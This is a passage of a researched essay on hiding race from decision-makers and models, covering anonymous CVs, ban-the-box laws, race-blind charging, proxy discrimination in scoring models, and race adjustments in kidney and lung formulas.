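| Ordinary CVs | 1 in 10 | 1 in 8 |
| Anonymous CVs | 1 in 22 | 1 in 6 |

The economists give two reasons. First, firms could refuse to take part, and those that agreed had tended to treat minority candidates relatively well, so anonymity had less bias to remove. Second, recruiters seem to have made allowances, since a gap in employment or a lack of relevant experience may count for less if they know that the candidate has faced more obstacles than most. Removing the name and address left these weaknesses visible but hid the reason for excusing them.

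The firms most likely to discriminate were also the most likely to stay out of the trial, so it doesn't show what would happen if a government made anonymous CVs compulsory. Research elsewhere has had better results. *Blind Justice* (Chohlas-Wood, Nudell et al., 2021) cites one study in which anonymous CVs led to more interviews for women and minorities, and another in which the benefit disappeared at the interview, where employers could see the candidates.

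### Ban the box

Many American states and cities forbid employers to ask about criminal records on job application forms, which used to include a box for applicants to tick. Supporters expected these "ban the box" laws to narrow racial gaps in employment, because a larger share of Black men than of white men have records. The laws hide an applicant's record, but employers can still see the applicant's race or a name that suggests it.

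Suppose an employer rejects anyone with a criminal record, and 30 of 100 Black applicants and 10 of 100 white applicants have one. If the application form has a box asking about records, the employer considers 70 Black and 90 white applicants. Without the box, an employer that will accept a 10% risk of hiring someone with a record, but not a 30% risk, could use race to estimate the risk and consider all the white applicants and none of the Black ones. The 70 Black applicants without records could no longer use the form to show that they have none. Rejecting them because of their race is illegal disparate treatment under Title VII, but a rejected applicant would find it hard to prove.

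Agan and Starr tested for this in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination* (2018). They sent about 15,000 fictitious online applications to employers in New Jersey and New York City before and after the laws took effect, randomly varying whether the applicant had a typically Black or white name and whether he had a criminal record. At companies that had to remove the box, white applicants received 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants before the laws and 43% more afterwards. The size of the change suggested that employers overestimated the difference in conviction rates between Black and white applicants.

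Doleac and Hansen studied employment rather than callbacks in *The Unintended Consequences of "Ban the Box"* (2020). Using a national household survey, they compared places that adopted ban-the-box laws at different times. They estimated that the laws reduced employment among young Black men without a college degree by 3.4 percentage points, or about 5%.

That result has not held up as well as the field experiment. In *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box*, Burton and Wasser corrected errors in the dates and coverage of the laws. The original survey still gave a similar estimate, but the much larger American Community Survey no longer showed any clear effect. Craigie (2020), in *Ban the Box, Convictions, and Public Employment*, found that the laws raised public employment among people with convictions by about 30%, with no sign that young Black men lost out. Employers in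 the field experiment seem to have guessed criminal records from race, but it is uncertain how many Black men were left without work as a result.

### Race-blind charging

Prosecutors decide whether to charge a suspect largely from a police report, so it is easier to hide a suspect's race from them than to hide an applicant's race from a job interviewer. In a pilot in San Francisco that began in 2019, Chohlas-Wood and colleagues used software to remove five kinds of information from reports: explicit mentions of race, some physical descriptions such as hair colour, people's names, locations, and the names of police officers, because a prosecutor might know which area an officer usually patrolled. The software replaced each item with a label such as "Victim 1" or "neighborhood" so that the report still made sense.

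A prosecutor read the masked report and recorded a preliminary decision. A day or two later, the same prosecutor saw the full file, including any photographs and video, and made the final decision. If the two decisions differed, the prosecutor had to explain why.

To check the masking, the researchers measured how well a reader could guess whether a case involved a Black suspect. They used the AUC, which is the chance that, given one case with a Black suspect and one without, the reader rates the first as more likely to involve a Black suspect. Random guessing would score 0.5.

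| What the guesser had | Guesser | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The alleged offence only | Statistical model | 0.63 |
| The masked report, read one at a time | Member of the research team | 0.65 |
| The masked report, read in pairs | Member of the research team | 0.70 |
| The masked report | Statistical model | 0.75 |
| The full file, apart from race itself | Statistical model | 0.92 |

A prosecutor has to know the alleged offence, so masking can't lower the figure much below 0.63. The researcher who read the masked reports came close to that. The model did somewhat better, so the reports still contained clues, and an experienced prosecutor might notice some that the researcher missed.

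Prosecutors carried out just over 400 masked reviews. The researchers compared the final charging rates in those cases with the rates in cases without masked review.

| Suspect | Charged after a masked review | Charged without one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black | 52% | 56% |
| Hispanic | 68% | 51% |
| White | 55% | 49% |
| Asian | 47% | 53% |
| All | 57% | 52% |

The researchers describe the differences as generally small, but the difference for Hispanic suspects is not small, and it is the opposite of what one would expect if masking had removed a bias against them. However, the masked cases were not a perfectly random sample. After adjusting for the offence, the prosecutor and other factors, the researchers found no statistically significant effect for any group, though with so few cases they could easily have missed a moderate one.

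The researchers had not expected much change, because six years of earlier decisions in the same office showed no significant racial difference once they had adjusted for the facts of each case. Hiding race can help only if people cannot guess it and there is bias to remove. The software largely prevented guessing, but there seems to have been little bias to remove.

Studies of other prosecutors differ on how common such bias is. Robertson, Baughman and Wright (2019), in *Race and Class*, gave prosecutors invented cases with the suspect's race varied at random, and found no racial bias in their charging decisions. Starr and Rehavi analysed data on 36,659 people in the federal system and traced much of the gap between Black and white defendants' sentences to the initial charge, especially to charges with mandatory minimum sentences. Using invented cases rules out hidden differences between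 suspects but may not show how prosecutors behave at work, while the federal data reflect real decisions but cannot rule out those differences.

The pilot also raised a concern that masking could make prosecutors harsher. They leaned towards charging in 68% of cases when they saw only the masked reports, compared with 57% after seeing the full file. Removing personal details may have made them less sympathetic, or they may have expected the full file to contain more evidence than it did. They may also have wanted to avoid explaining a change from dismissal to charge. They reversed their preliminary decision in 144 of 416 cases, about 35%. The second review can bring in good evidence, but it also makes race visible again.

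### California's requirement

In 2022, California's legislature unanimously passed a law requiring prosecutors to review cases in two stages from January 2025, with exceptions for some crimes. According to the Commission on State Mandates' *Race-Blind Charging* (2026), prosecutors must mask race in at least the narrative part of the police report, decide whether to charge, and then review the full file. They must record any change of decision and the reason. Counties must also collect data on the results, including the race of suspects in cases where the decision changed. The law therefore hides race from the prosecutor at the first stage but keeps it available to anyone checking the system.

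*Seven Months In, Race-Blind Charging Faces Test In Calif.* (Poggio, 2025) reports that district attorneys using the university-built software estimated that the extra review added about 20% to the time they spent on masked cases. San Francisco, where the pilot took place, said it could not comply without another $1.4 million. In August 2026 the commission voted 6–0 that the state must reimburse local agencies. A bill introduced in the New York Assembly (2026) would create a similar requirement there.

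The current version of the software uses a large language model for masking. In *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood, 2026), its developers tested it on subsets of 4,879 police reports from 42 states. After masking, 3.3% of reports still contained something California requires prosecutors to remove, compared with 98.2% before. Even one missed name in a long report counted as a failure. Californian prosecutors used the software on at least 119,030 cases in 2025.

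California requires prosecutors' offices to remove from reports only explicit mentions of race, descriptions of skin colour, and names. Walia and colleagues found that reports masked to this standard still contained considerable information about race, particularly in addresses and the names of neighbourhoods and shops. Their software also removes locations and more of the physical descriptions, which eliminated 43.1% of the remaining information about race. Prosecutors may therefore still be able to guess a person's race if their office does only what the state requires. Designers of scoring models face the same difficulty with data that act as proxies for race.

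There is still little evidence about whether the law has changed who gets charged. Yolo County, which adopted the system in 2021, found no statistically significant racial difference in charging, according to Poggio. That could mean that masking worked or that there was no bias to begin with.

A randomised trial could separate the two explanations. Chohlas-Wood, Goel and Nyarko (2023) registered one, also called *Blind Justice*, that would assign about 49,000 cases at five sites to masked or ordinary review. They calculated that the trial would have about an 81% chance of detecting the effect of masking if bias raised the charging rate for Black and Hispanic suspects by 2.75 percentage points relative to others and masking removed nine-tenths of that gap. The San Francisco pilot could not have detected an effect that small. The trial will also measure whether masking makes prosecutors harsher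 towards everyone. As of April 2026, its registry entry listed no results.

Some public defenders expect the law to achieve little even if the masking is perfect. Brendon Woods, the chief public defender in Alameda County, told Poggio that the cases reaching prosecutors come from overpoliced neighbourhoods whose residents are mostly Black and brown. If police arrest Black people for conduct they overlook in white people, a prosecutor who treats identical reports the same way will still pass on that disparity, because police never wrote reports about the white people.

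## Removing race from a model's inputs

Developers can remove race from a scoring model's inputs far more easily than a prosecutor's office can mask it in a police report, because race is usually a single column they can delete. Computer scientists call this approach "fairness through unawareness". Yang and Dobbie (2020) reviewed eight common American tools for policing, bail, sentencing and parole in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms* and found that none takes race as an input.

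Removing race from a model's inputs rarely removes the information it carried, because other inputs correlate with race. Each of these proxies may give only a weak clue to a person's race, but together they can give a strong one. A model can learn to use them without being designed to look for race, because training puts weight on anything that helps predict the label. For example, if loan defaults are more common in one racial group for reasons the data don't record, inputs that track race will help predict default, and the model will rely on them.

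### Two districts

A hypothetical lender has 1,000 Black and 1,000 white applicants. In every district, 20% of Black applicants and 10% of white applicants default. The lender's model receives only each applicant's district.

| | Black applicants | White applicants | Would default | Race-blind score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| District A | 800 | 200 | 160 + 20 = 180 | 18% |
| District B | 200 | 800 | 40 + 80 = 120 | 12% |

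The lender approves anyone with a predicted risk below 15%, which means everyone in B and nobody in A. It therefore lends to 80% of white applicants and 20% of Black applicants, although the model never receives anyone's race. Within each racial group, applicants in A and B are equally risky, but the lender turns down a white applicant in A because most of her neighbours are Black.

Yang and Dobbie explain the effect with a standard formula from statistics:

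weight in the race-blind model = the input's own weight + (weight of race × how closely the input tracks race)

An input's own weight is the weight it would get in a model that also included race. For district, that is zero. Being Black adds 10 percentage points of risk, and the share of Black applicants is 0.8 in district A and 0.2 in district B, a difference of 0.6. When race is left out, district therefore gets a weight of 0 + (10 × 0.6) = 6 points, which is the gap between the two districts' scores. Yang and Dobbie call the part in brackets the proxy effect.

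An input can be correlated with race without having a proxy effect. In the hypothetical screening model described earlier, experience was more common among white applicants, but race added no predictive power beyond experience, so the part in brackets was zero.

### Averaging race out

Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed a way to remove proxy effects without throwing the inputs away. Yang and Dobbie recommend it for criminal justice. It has two steps:

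1. Fit the model to past records with race included. District then keeps only the weight it earns within each racial group.
2. Score new applicants with those weights, but enter the average value of race for everybody instead of each person's own.

In the example, the first step estimates a base risk of 10%, adds 10 points for being Black, and adds nothing for living in A. Half the applicants are Black, so the second step adds 5 points to everyone's score instead, and everyone scores 15%. If the lender only dropped the race term, everyone would score 10%, which is below the applicants' average risk of 15%.

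The lender now can't tell its applicants apart. If it has money for 1,000 loans, it might as well draw lots.

Better data would improve the model's predictions more than race would. Suppose defaults depend on savings, and in both districts 75% of white applicants and 25% of Black applicants have savings. People with savings default 5% of the time and people without them 25%, whatever their race. These figures produce the same overall default rates, 10% for white applicants and 20% for Black applicants, but adding race or district to a model that already includes savings would not make its predictions more accurate.

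| Model | Black applicants approved | White applicants approved | Defaults on 1,000 loans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Receives race | 0% | 100% | 100 |
| Receives district only | 20% | 80% | 120 |
| Race averaged out, loans by lot | 50% | 50% | 150 |
| Receives savings | 25% | 75% | 50 |

A ban on using race leads to 20 extra defaults for this lender, and averaging race out leads to another 30, because district was useful only as a clue to race. Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, think the law should accept extra defaults of this kind. They argue that when a legislature forbids even statistically accurate discrimination, it mainly wants to prevent the bad outcome for the group, so it matters little whether a firm produces that outcome by using race or a stand-in for it.

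Recording savings removes the proxy effect and gives the lender by far the fewest defaults. It hardly narrows the racial gap in approvals, because savings are also unequal. Prince and Schwarcz give a real example of more direct data. Car insurers have less need to infer carefulness from a driver's sex if they record how often the driver brakes suddenly. Prince and Schwarcz warn that extra data also intrudes on privacy and can make a model better at reconstructing the trait it is not supposed to use.

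### What happened in New York's bail data

Yang and Dobbie tested the repair on 264,379 cases of Black and white men whom New York City judges released before trial between 2008 and 2013. They predicted whether a defendant would miss a court date from age, current charge, past convictions, past missed court dates and other inputs similar to those of a prominent bail tool. Every input was correlated with race. When they added race as an input, they estimated that Black defendants were 3.5 percentage points more likely to miss court than otherwise similar white defendants.

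They then simulated a city that releases the 50%, 70% or 90% of defendants with the lowest scores. Black men made up 76% of the sample.

| Share of defendants released | Black share of those released: race included | Race deleted | Race averaged out | Missed court: race deleted | Race averaged out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 63.6% | 69.5% | 70.4% | 8.38% | 8.40% |
| 70% | 69.0% | 71.8% | 72.2% | 10.20% | 10.23% |
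| 90% | 73.8% | 74.3% | 74.3% | 12.61% | 12.60% |

Yang and Dobbie estimate that, at a 50% release rate, averaging race out across the whole city would have freed about 3,500 more Black defendants over the five years than deleting race would have, with 76 more failures to appear. Since the total number released is fixed, about 3,500 fewer white defendants would have gone free. Their alternative fix, training the model on white defendants only and applying it to everyone, gave a similar result at that release rate.

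Yang and Dobbie found small proxy effects, although they treat these results as evidence of the folly of relying on race-blind models. At a 50% release rate, deleting race raised the Black share of those released by 5.9 points, and averaging race out added 0.9. At a 90% release rate, averaging race out added almost nothing. The proxy effects were small because most weights barely changed when race was removed. For example, being ten years older lowered the predicted risk by 2.6 points with race included and by 2.8 points without it. An effect as large as the one in the district example requires an input that tracks race closely and has little predictive value of its own. The simulation leaves out the men whom judges kept in jail, who might have behaved differently if released.

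### Using race to remove race

The repair creates a paradox for anyone who wants a colour-blind decision, because the lender must know the race of the people in its past records to stop district from standing in for race. A lender that refuses to collect racial data can't remove the proxy effect this way.

Prince and Schwarcz call the method promising but expect legal trouble because, in their view, it explicitly discriminates by race to protect people from the effects of discrimination. They also worry that a firm that measures how well race predicts its losses will be tempted to use race. Yang and Dobbie reply that nobody's own race enters their score, so two people who differ only in race get the same result. This is also true of an ordinary race-blind model, but the method also stops the lender from penalising applicants for living where most Black applicants live.

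*The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, an article in the *California Law Review*, objects more fundamentally that officials have long used the supposed proxies to decide what race people were, whereas the repair assumes that race and its proxies are separate. In the 1920s Bhagat Singh Thind, an immigrant from India, claimed the right to become an American citizen, which the law then limited to white people and people of African descent. The appeals court asked the Supreme Court whether a high-caste Hindu of Indian blood, born in Amritsar, was white. The question included caste, religion, ancestry and birthplace, and the Supreme Court ruled that such a person was not white.

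This is a good reason to be wary of calling the repaired model "colour-blind". It undermines the arithmetic less, because the arithmetic depends only on a recorded category that affects people's lives. The lender's 6-point penalty for district A disappears whatever one thinks race is.

### What counts as a proxy

People who argue about proxies often mean different things by the word. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, separates several of these meanings. An input has the *capacity* to be a proxy if someone could work out race from it. A model makes *use* of the input if changing it changes the prediction. "Zip code is a proxy for race in lending" is a claim about capacity, while "the model uses zip code as a proxy for race" is also a claim about use. Tschantz regards capacity as a matter of degree and concludes that no single definition of a proxy is correct.

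*Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) treats an input as a proxy only if it can predict the protected trait and affects the model's decisions. Prince and Schwarcz also require that the input be useful at least partly *because* it tracks the trait. They test for this by adding the trait to the model and checking whether the input still predicts as well as before.

A life insurer's model might charge more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans to have access to genetic tests for cancer risk. Membership would be a proxy for genetic risk, because it would stop predicting claims if the model included genetic data. It would probably not be a proxy for race, even if Black customers paid more, because membership would predict claims just as well if the model included race.

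*The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* argues that no formal property can determine whether an input is a proxy for race. Nearly all recorded data have some connection with race, so someone has to decide which connections are objectionable, and the article criticizes judges and programmers for deciding by intuition. For example, Hawaii let only descendants of the people living on the islands in 1778 vote for the trustees of a state agency. In *Rice v. Cayetano* (2000), the Supreme Court called ancestry a proxy for race, although some white people qualified to vote and some Polynesians didn't. Yet courts have refused to treat some hairstyles strongly associated with Black people as proxies for race.

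In the lending example, district is a proxy on any of these accounts. Guessing an applicant's race from their district would be right 80% of the time, and district determines every score. District's weight falls from 6 points to zero once the model includes race. Anyone who relies on judgement instead of a formula could point out that American governments helped to create segregated neighbourhoods.

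Income is harder to classify. It tracks race and lenders use it, so it has both capacity and use. It would probably pass most of Prince and Schwarcz's test, since people who earn more can more easily repay a loan, whatever their race. But its weight might fall a little when race enters the model, because income is also a clue to family wealth. Income would then count as a proxy under the words "at least partly", as would most of the inputs in the New York data. The definition needs a threshold, and choosing one is a value judgement, as *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* would predict. *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions* suggests that lawmakers could gradually develop caps on how much "proxy power" an input may have.

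Prince and Schwarcz's test can detect an input that stands in for race, but not a bias that the input and the label share. In an invented example from Yang and Dobbie, a criminal record adds 70.7 points to the risk of missing court in a race-blind model, but 54.1 points once race is included. Nearly a quarter of the original weight is therefore a proxy effect. The rest passes the test, but it may still reflect bias. If the label is a new arrest and the policing is biased, old arrests may predict new ones well within each race, because the same policing produced both.

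The definition matters more in Europe, where the ban on direct discrimination does not require intent. In *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024), Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues say the ban can cover a criterion that is "inextricably linked" to a protected trait, as pregnancy is to sex. They propose that a claimant should show both capacity and use. An organisation can usually justify indirect discrimination but hardly ever direct discrimination, so a claimant has much to gain from proving the direct kind. A district where 80% of applicants are Black is probably too loosely linked to race to qualify, although Weerts and colleagues describe the European case law as intuitive and sometimes inconsistent.

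### Why not delete every proxy?

A developer who wants no proxy effects and no racial data could delete every input that is correlated with race. Some criminal justice tools do this in part. Of the eight that Yang and Dobbie reviewed, six leave out education, and some of those six also leave out employment, but all eight use some measure of past crime. Yang and Dobbie found no clear principle behind these choices.

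A strict rule against inputs correlated with race would have excluded every input to the New York model. Even if a few inputs had remained, they would probably have predicted poorly. Such a rule would also hurt the people it is meant to protect, because a bail model without data on missed court dates can't distinguish a Black defendant who has always come to court from one who never has.

Deleting only the obvious proxies has a different problem. Prince and Schwarcz expect a model with enough data to shift its weight to less obvious ones, such as television habits or spending patterns. A developer who drops zip code may therefore have a model that looks more neutral and behaves much as it did before. (Choosing or dropping an input because of its racial effect also raises a separate legal question.)

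### A health model that predicted the wrong thing

The repairs described so far assume that the label is a fair measure of what the organisation cares about. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes a model whose label was not. American health systems used the model to find patients who needed extra care, such as closer attention from nurses. Unlike some medical formulas, it did not take race as an input. It used insurance records, including diagnoses, prescriptions and past bills, to predict each patient's costs for the following year.

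The researchers examined the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients with the top 3% of scores for the extra-care programme and asked doctors to consider many of those with lower scores.

The model predicted costs well for both groups. Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same, but the Black patients were sicker. At the score needed for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, blood sugar and other test results than white patients with the same score.

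The disparity arose because the model was trained to predict the cost of a patient's care, which was used as a measure of need. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients because they received less care. Poverty can make it harder to get to a clinic or take time off work, and Black patients may trust doctors less or get worse treatment from them. The model therefore underestimated the needs of patients who had gone without care.

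To estimate the harm, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the threshold were equally sick. The share of automatically selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained new models on the same kind of data, still without race. Black patients made up about 14% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, and about 27% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The researchers then worked with the model's manufacturer on data from 3.7 million patients. Black patients had more chronic conditions than white patients with the same score, and a label that combined health and cost reduced that gap by 84%.

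Averaging race out of the original model would probably have done little. The method keeps an input's predictive power within each racial group, and past spending predicts future spending among both Black and white patients. Two equally sick people with different past bills would still have received different scores. Prince and Schwarcz note that Altenburger and Ho, who examined the method in restaurant inspections, similarly cautioned that it may be unsuitable when the disparity comes from bias.

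The doctors who reviewed the scores corrected only a small part of the problem. The researchers could find the problem because they knew patients' race and had measures of health that did not depend on spending.

### Where race-blind models do well

A race-blind model can work well if its label is sound and adding race would not improve its predictions. It may also be worth using when those conditions don't quite hold, because the alternative is often a person who can see or guess race and may be biased.

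Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, used New York City bail cases from the same years as Yang and Dobbie's to train a model without race. They estimated that if judges had followed the model, the city could have jailed up to 42% fewer defendants with no increase in pretrial misconduct. They also estimated that it could have made large gains while reducing racial disparities. These simulations depend on estimates of how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, and real judges may ignore a model's advice.

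The model can do better than the judges and still be unfair. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021) also trained a race-blind model on New York data and found that it discriminated against Black defendants, meaning that it treated them worse than white defendants who were equally likely to misbehave if released.

Automation has also helped Black-owned firms get credit where it involved no risk prediction. During the pandemic, the American government guaranteed emergency loans to small businesses. Lenders still chose which firms to serve, but they had no reason to predict defaults or treat a firm's district as a sign of risk. *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* (Howell, Kuchler and colleagues, 2024) found that Black-owned firms got these loans mainly from automated online lenders, especially in places with more racial hostility.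 When traditional banks automated their procedures, they lent more to Black-owned firms. Part of the improvement came from removing biased people from the decision.

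## Race as a predictor in medical formulas

Doctors have openly used race as an input in some formulas for decades. The usual sides are reversed in medicine, where many advocates of racial equity want race removed, while some researchers warn that removing it will harm minority patients. So far the advocates of removal are winning. Vyas and Levy (2026), in *From Recommendation to Reality*, count at least eight formulas that specialists have revised to remove race since 2020. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) also reports that a growing number of medical specialties and institutions are moving away from race-based tools.

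### The accuracy argument

Suppose a fact about patients, such as a blood test result, predicts disease strongly in one racial group and weakly in another. A race-blind formula has to give that fact a single weight, so it will misjudge at least one of the groups. A race-aware formula can give it two. In the logistic regression formula described earlier, the sum that determines the score becomes, for one input x:

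b + w·x + r·race + v·(x × race)

Here race is 1 for a Black patient and 0 for a white one. The weight r raises or lowers every Black patient's result by the same amount, and v changes how much x counts for Black patients. Leaving race out of the formula is equivalent to setting r and v to zero.

Critics often object that race is a social construct, not a biological category. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) replies that a useful predictor only needs a statistical association with the outcome, even if nobody knows the reason for it. That is correct about prediction, but the argument also assumes that the formula predicts the right thing and that doctors have no better measurement than race. The first assumption was false for the model that used medical costs as a stand-in for need.

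### Two cancer studies

In *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) followed 77,836 adults in 12 southeastern states, 69% of them Black, and predicted who would develop colorectal cancer within ten years. A family history of the disease, one of the inputs, raised the odds of getting it by 74% among white participants but made no difference among Black participants.

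The likely reason is that family history information is less reliable for Black patients. Black participants had slightly more cancer than white participants, yet fewer of them reported a family history (5.9% against 8.4%) and more said they didn't know (7.2% against 4.4%). A Black patient's report of no family history is therefore weaker evidence of low risk than the same report from a white patient.

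The table compares each formula's results for four people who are otherwise alike. Each figure is the person's odds of cancer relative to a white participant with no reported family history.

| | Race-blind formula | Race-aware formula |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White, no family history | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| White, family history | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Black, no family history | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Black, family history | 1.3 | 1.4 |

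If a clinic screened the half of participants with the highest scores, 66.1% of those screened would be Black under the race-blind formula and 74.4% under the race-aware one. Adding race barely improved how well the formula ranked Black participants against each other. The AUC rose from 0.608 to 0.611, where 0.5 is chance. This is expected, since adding race mostly moves Black participants up as a group.

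Poor family records can explain only a little of that increase. If 8.4% of Black participants really had a family history and all of them had wrongly said no, the average odds in the "no" group would be about 7% too high, whereas the race-aware formula raises them by 38%. Zink and colleagues suggest unequal screening, access to care and environment as other causes. The pattern in family history persisted when they added education, income and insurance to the formula, so race seems to provide information that none of these measures captured.

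The second study had mixed results, though it is often cited as showing that removing race harms minority patients. In *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023) used the records of 4,230 patients who had surgery for colorectal cancer at a large Californian health system. They predicted whether the cancer would return within three years, with and without race, and counted anyone with a predicted risk above 5% as needing close follow-up.

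| Patients | Recurrences missed, without race | Recurrences missed, with race | Flagged needlessly, without race | Flagged needlessly, with race |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White | 3.1% | 7.9% | 69.1% | 64.1% |
| Black | 8.3% | 7.0% | 65.0% | 74.9% |
| Hispanic | 12.0% | 9.2% | 70.0% | 75.7% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 10.0% | 1.6% | 64.4% | 81.9% |

Overall, both versions missed about 7% of recurrences. Adding race mainly changed whose recurrences the formula missed, with fewer among minority patients and more among white patients. Minority patients also had more unnecessary scans, though these do much less harm than an undetected cancer.

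Adding race made the predicted risks more realistic for Black patients in particular. Without it, the formula had underestimated the risk for high-risk Black patients and overestimated it for low-risk ones. But adding race also lowered the AUC for Black patients from 0.79 to 0.76 and slightly reduced the estimated clinical benefit. Only about 75 of the Black patients had a recurrence within three years, so the improvement from 8.3% to 7.0% represents about one person.

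Khor and colleagues also tested formulas that gave each racial group its own weight for every input. These ranked patients less well than the race-blind formula did, although the accuracy argument might seem to favour them. A few hundred patients in a group are too few to estimate that many extra weights reliably.

### The kidney multiplier

Doctors usually estimate how well a patient's kidneys filter blood instead of measuring it directly. The estimate, called eGFR, depends on the patient's age, sex and blood level of creatinine, a waste product that comes mostly from muscle. In the studies behind the older equations, Black participants had better kidney function on average than other participants with the same creatinine level. The equations therefore raised the result for Black patients by about 16% to 21%, according to *Removing race from kidney function algorithm helped more Black patients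 access transplants* (Oza, 2026).

American patients can start to build up waiting time for a transplant once their eGFR falls to 20, even if they are not yet on dialysis. Suppose a white patient and a Black patient of the same age and sex have the same blood test result, which gives an eGFR of 18 before any adjustment. The white patient qualifies, but the Black patient does not, because the smaller multiplier raises her eGFR to 20.9 and the larger one raises it to 21.8.

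A Black patient would qualify for the transplant waiting list only when her unadjusted result had fallen to 17.2 or 16.5. If that result falls by two points a year, she joins the list 1.4 to 1.7 years later than a white patient with the same test results. The Markup's *Is the patient Black?* (2025) describes the effect as years of delayed access to transplants for Black patients.

In 2021 kidney researchers published new equations without race. They fitted these to data from Black and non-Black patients together, so estimates from the version that uses only creatinine are a compromise between the groups. Khor and colleagues cite research showing that leaving race out makes an equation underestimate Black patients' kidney function relative to white patients'. They also cite the new equations as a case where researchers replaced race with other factors without losing accuracy for either group.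 One of those factors is cystatin C, a blood protein that depends less on muscle than creatinine does.

### Giving back waiting time

A new equation could not restore waiting time that patients had already lost, so the national transplant network ordered hospitals to find Black patients on their waiting lists whose start dates the multiplier had delayed, and to apply for corrections. A patient who qualified in 2020 under the old equation, but would have qualified in 2018 under a race-free one, could have those two years added to their waiting time.

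By June 2025, the policy had moved 21,119 Black patients up the lists, Lapid reported for Reuters in 2026. Researchers estimated that it led to 5.3 more transplants for every 1,000 times a Black candidate joined a list, with no significant change in the rates for other groups. Because donated kidneys are scarce, some other candidates presumably waited longer, but the delay was probably spread across too many people for the researchers to detect.

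The credits are a race-conscious remedy for a formula that used race, and they avoid most of the objections judges have raised to such remedies. The network could identify the formula that caused the harm, and hospitals could recalculate each patient's old results to see how much time that patient had lost, so nobody had to estimate the effects of discrimination in society at large. White candidates got no credit because the multiplier had never been applied to them. Even Justice Thomas, who accepts that a government may remedy racial harm it caused, might find this remedy hard to fault. But hospitals could find the affected patients only because they had recorded race.

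### Lung function

In a common lung test, the patient blows hard into a tube, and the laboratory compares the volume of air with the volume expected from a healthy person of the same age, height and sex. *Research race-specific reference values and lung function impairment, breathlessness and prognosis* explains that older equations multiplied the expected volume by 0.88 for Black patients and 0.94 for Asian patients. In 2012 the Global Lung Function Initiative, an international group, published separate equations for each racial group, which had a similar effect.

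A lower expected volume makes a patient look healthier. Suppose the equations expect 4.00 litres from a white man and 3.52 litres from a Black man of the same age and height, while a race-neutral equation expects 3.76 litres from both. Suppose also that doctors treat anything below 80% of the expected volume as a sign of disease. (Laboratories now use a more statistical cut-off, but the logic is the same.)

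| Air the patient blows out | White patient, old equation | Black patient, old equation | Either patient, race-neutral equation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.9 litres | 73% | 82% | 77% |
| 3.1 litres | 78% | 88% | 82% |

Under the race-neutral equation, a Black man who exhales 2.9 litres is newly diagnosed, and a white man who exhales 3.1 litres no longer qualifies for a diagnosis. In April 2023, the American Thoracic Society, which represents lung specialists, recommended switching to race-neutral equations.

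*Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation* compared the two sets of equations on the same people. Removing race from the equations raised the number of Black people with signs of restriction (lungs that cannot fill properly) by nearly 40%. In a hospital system that serves many poorer patients, 34.2% of Black patients' tests of total lung capacity changed from normal to abnormal, compared with 5.4% of white patients' tests (*Adopting Global Lung Function Initiative Reference Equations Alters Pulmonary Function Testing Interpretation*). But the system's laboratory was replacing much older equations, so removing race was not the only cause.

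According to the accuracy argument, the new equations may well have labelled some of these people as ill when they were healthy. *Examining discordance in spirometry reference equations* reports that Black people's lung volumes are on average 12% to 15% lower than those of white people of the same age, sex and height. Race therefore helps a great deal in predicting how much air a healthy person can blow out.

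But race does not seem to help predict who is ill. *Race-Specific Spirometry Equations Do Not Improve Models of Dyspnea* found that race-specific equations were no better than the alternatives at explaining patients' breathlessness or the lung damage visible on scans. Research cited in *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* also found that low lung function has similar implications for mortality whatever the patient's race.

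Both findings make sense if "healthy" is partly the wrong standard. Some of the difference in average lung volume may come from polluted air or poor nutrition in childhood, which affect people who have no diagnosed illness. An equation fitted to healthy Black people would treat some of that damage as normal. It would predict the average accurately but still produce normal results for some patients who need treatment.

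### Can doctors measure it directly?

Whether race belongs in a formula depends partly on what it is a proxy for. In the kidney equations, it was mainly a proxy for an average difference in creatinine, and measuring cystatin C can serve much of the same purpose. In the lung equations, it may be a proxy for body shape, past exposure to pollution, or both. A long torso should change the lung function doctors expect, but damage from pollution should not. Direct measurements might distinguish these effects, which race cannot do.

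*Disentangling Proxies of Demographic Adjustments in Clinical Equations* (2025) tested how far other facts could replace race in predicting lung function. The researchers added measurements to a race-neutral equation one at a time and checked at each stage how much adding race would still reduce the average error for Black people.

| Latest measurement added | Error reduction from adding race, British data | Error reduction from adding race, American data |
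| --- | --- | --- |
| Height | 47.4% | 29.5% |
| Sitting height | 42.6% | 20.5% |
| Waist circumference | 40.3% | 0.9% |
| Immigration status | 24.8% | 10.7% |

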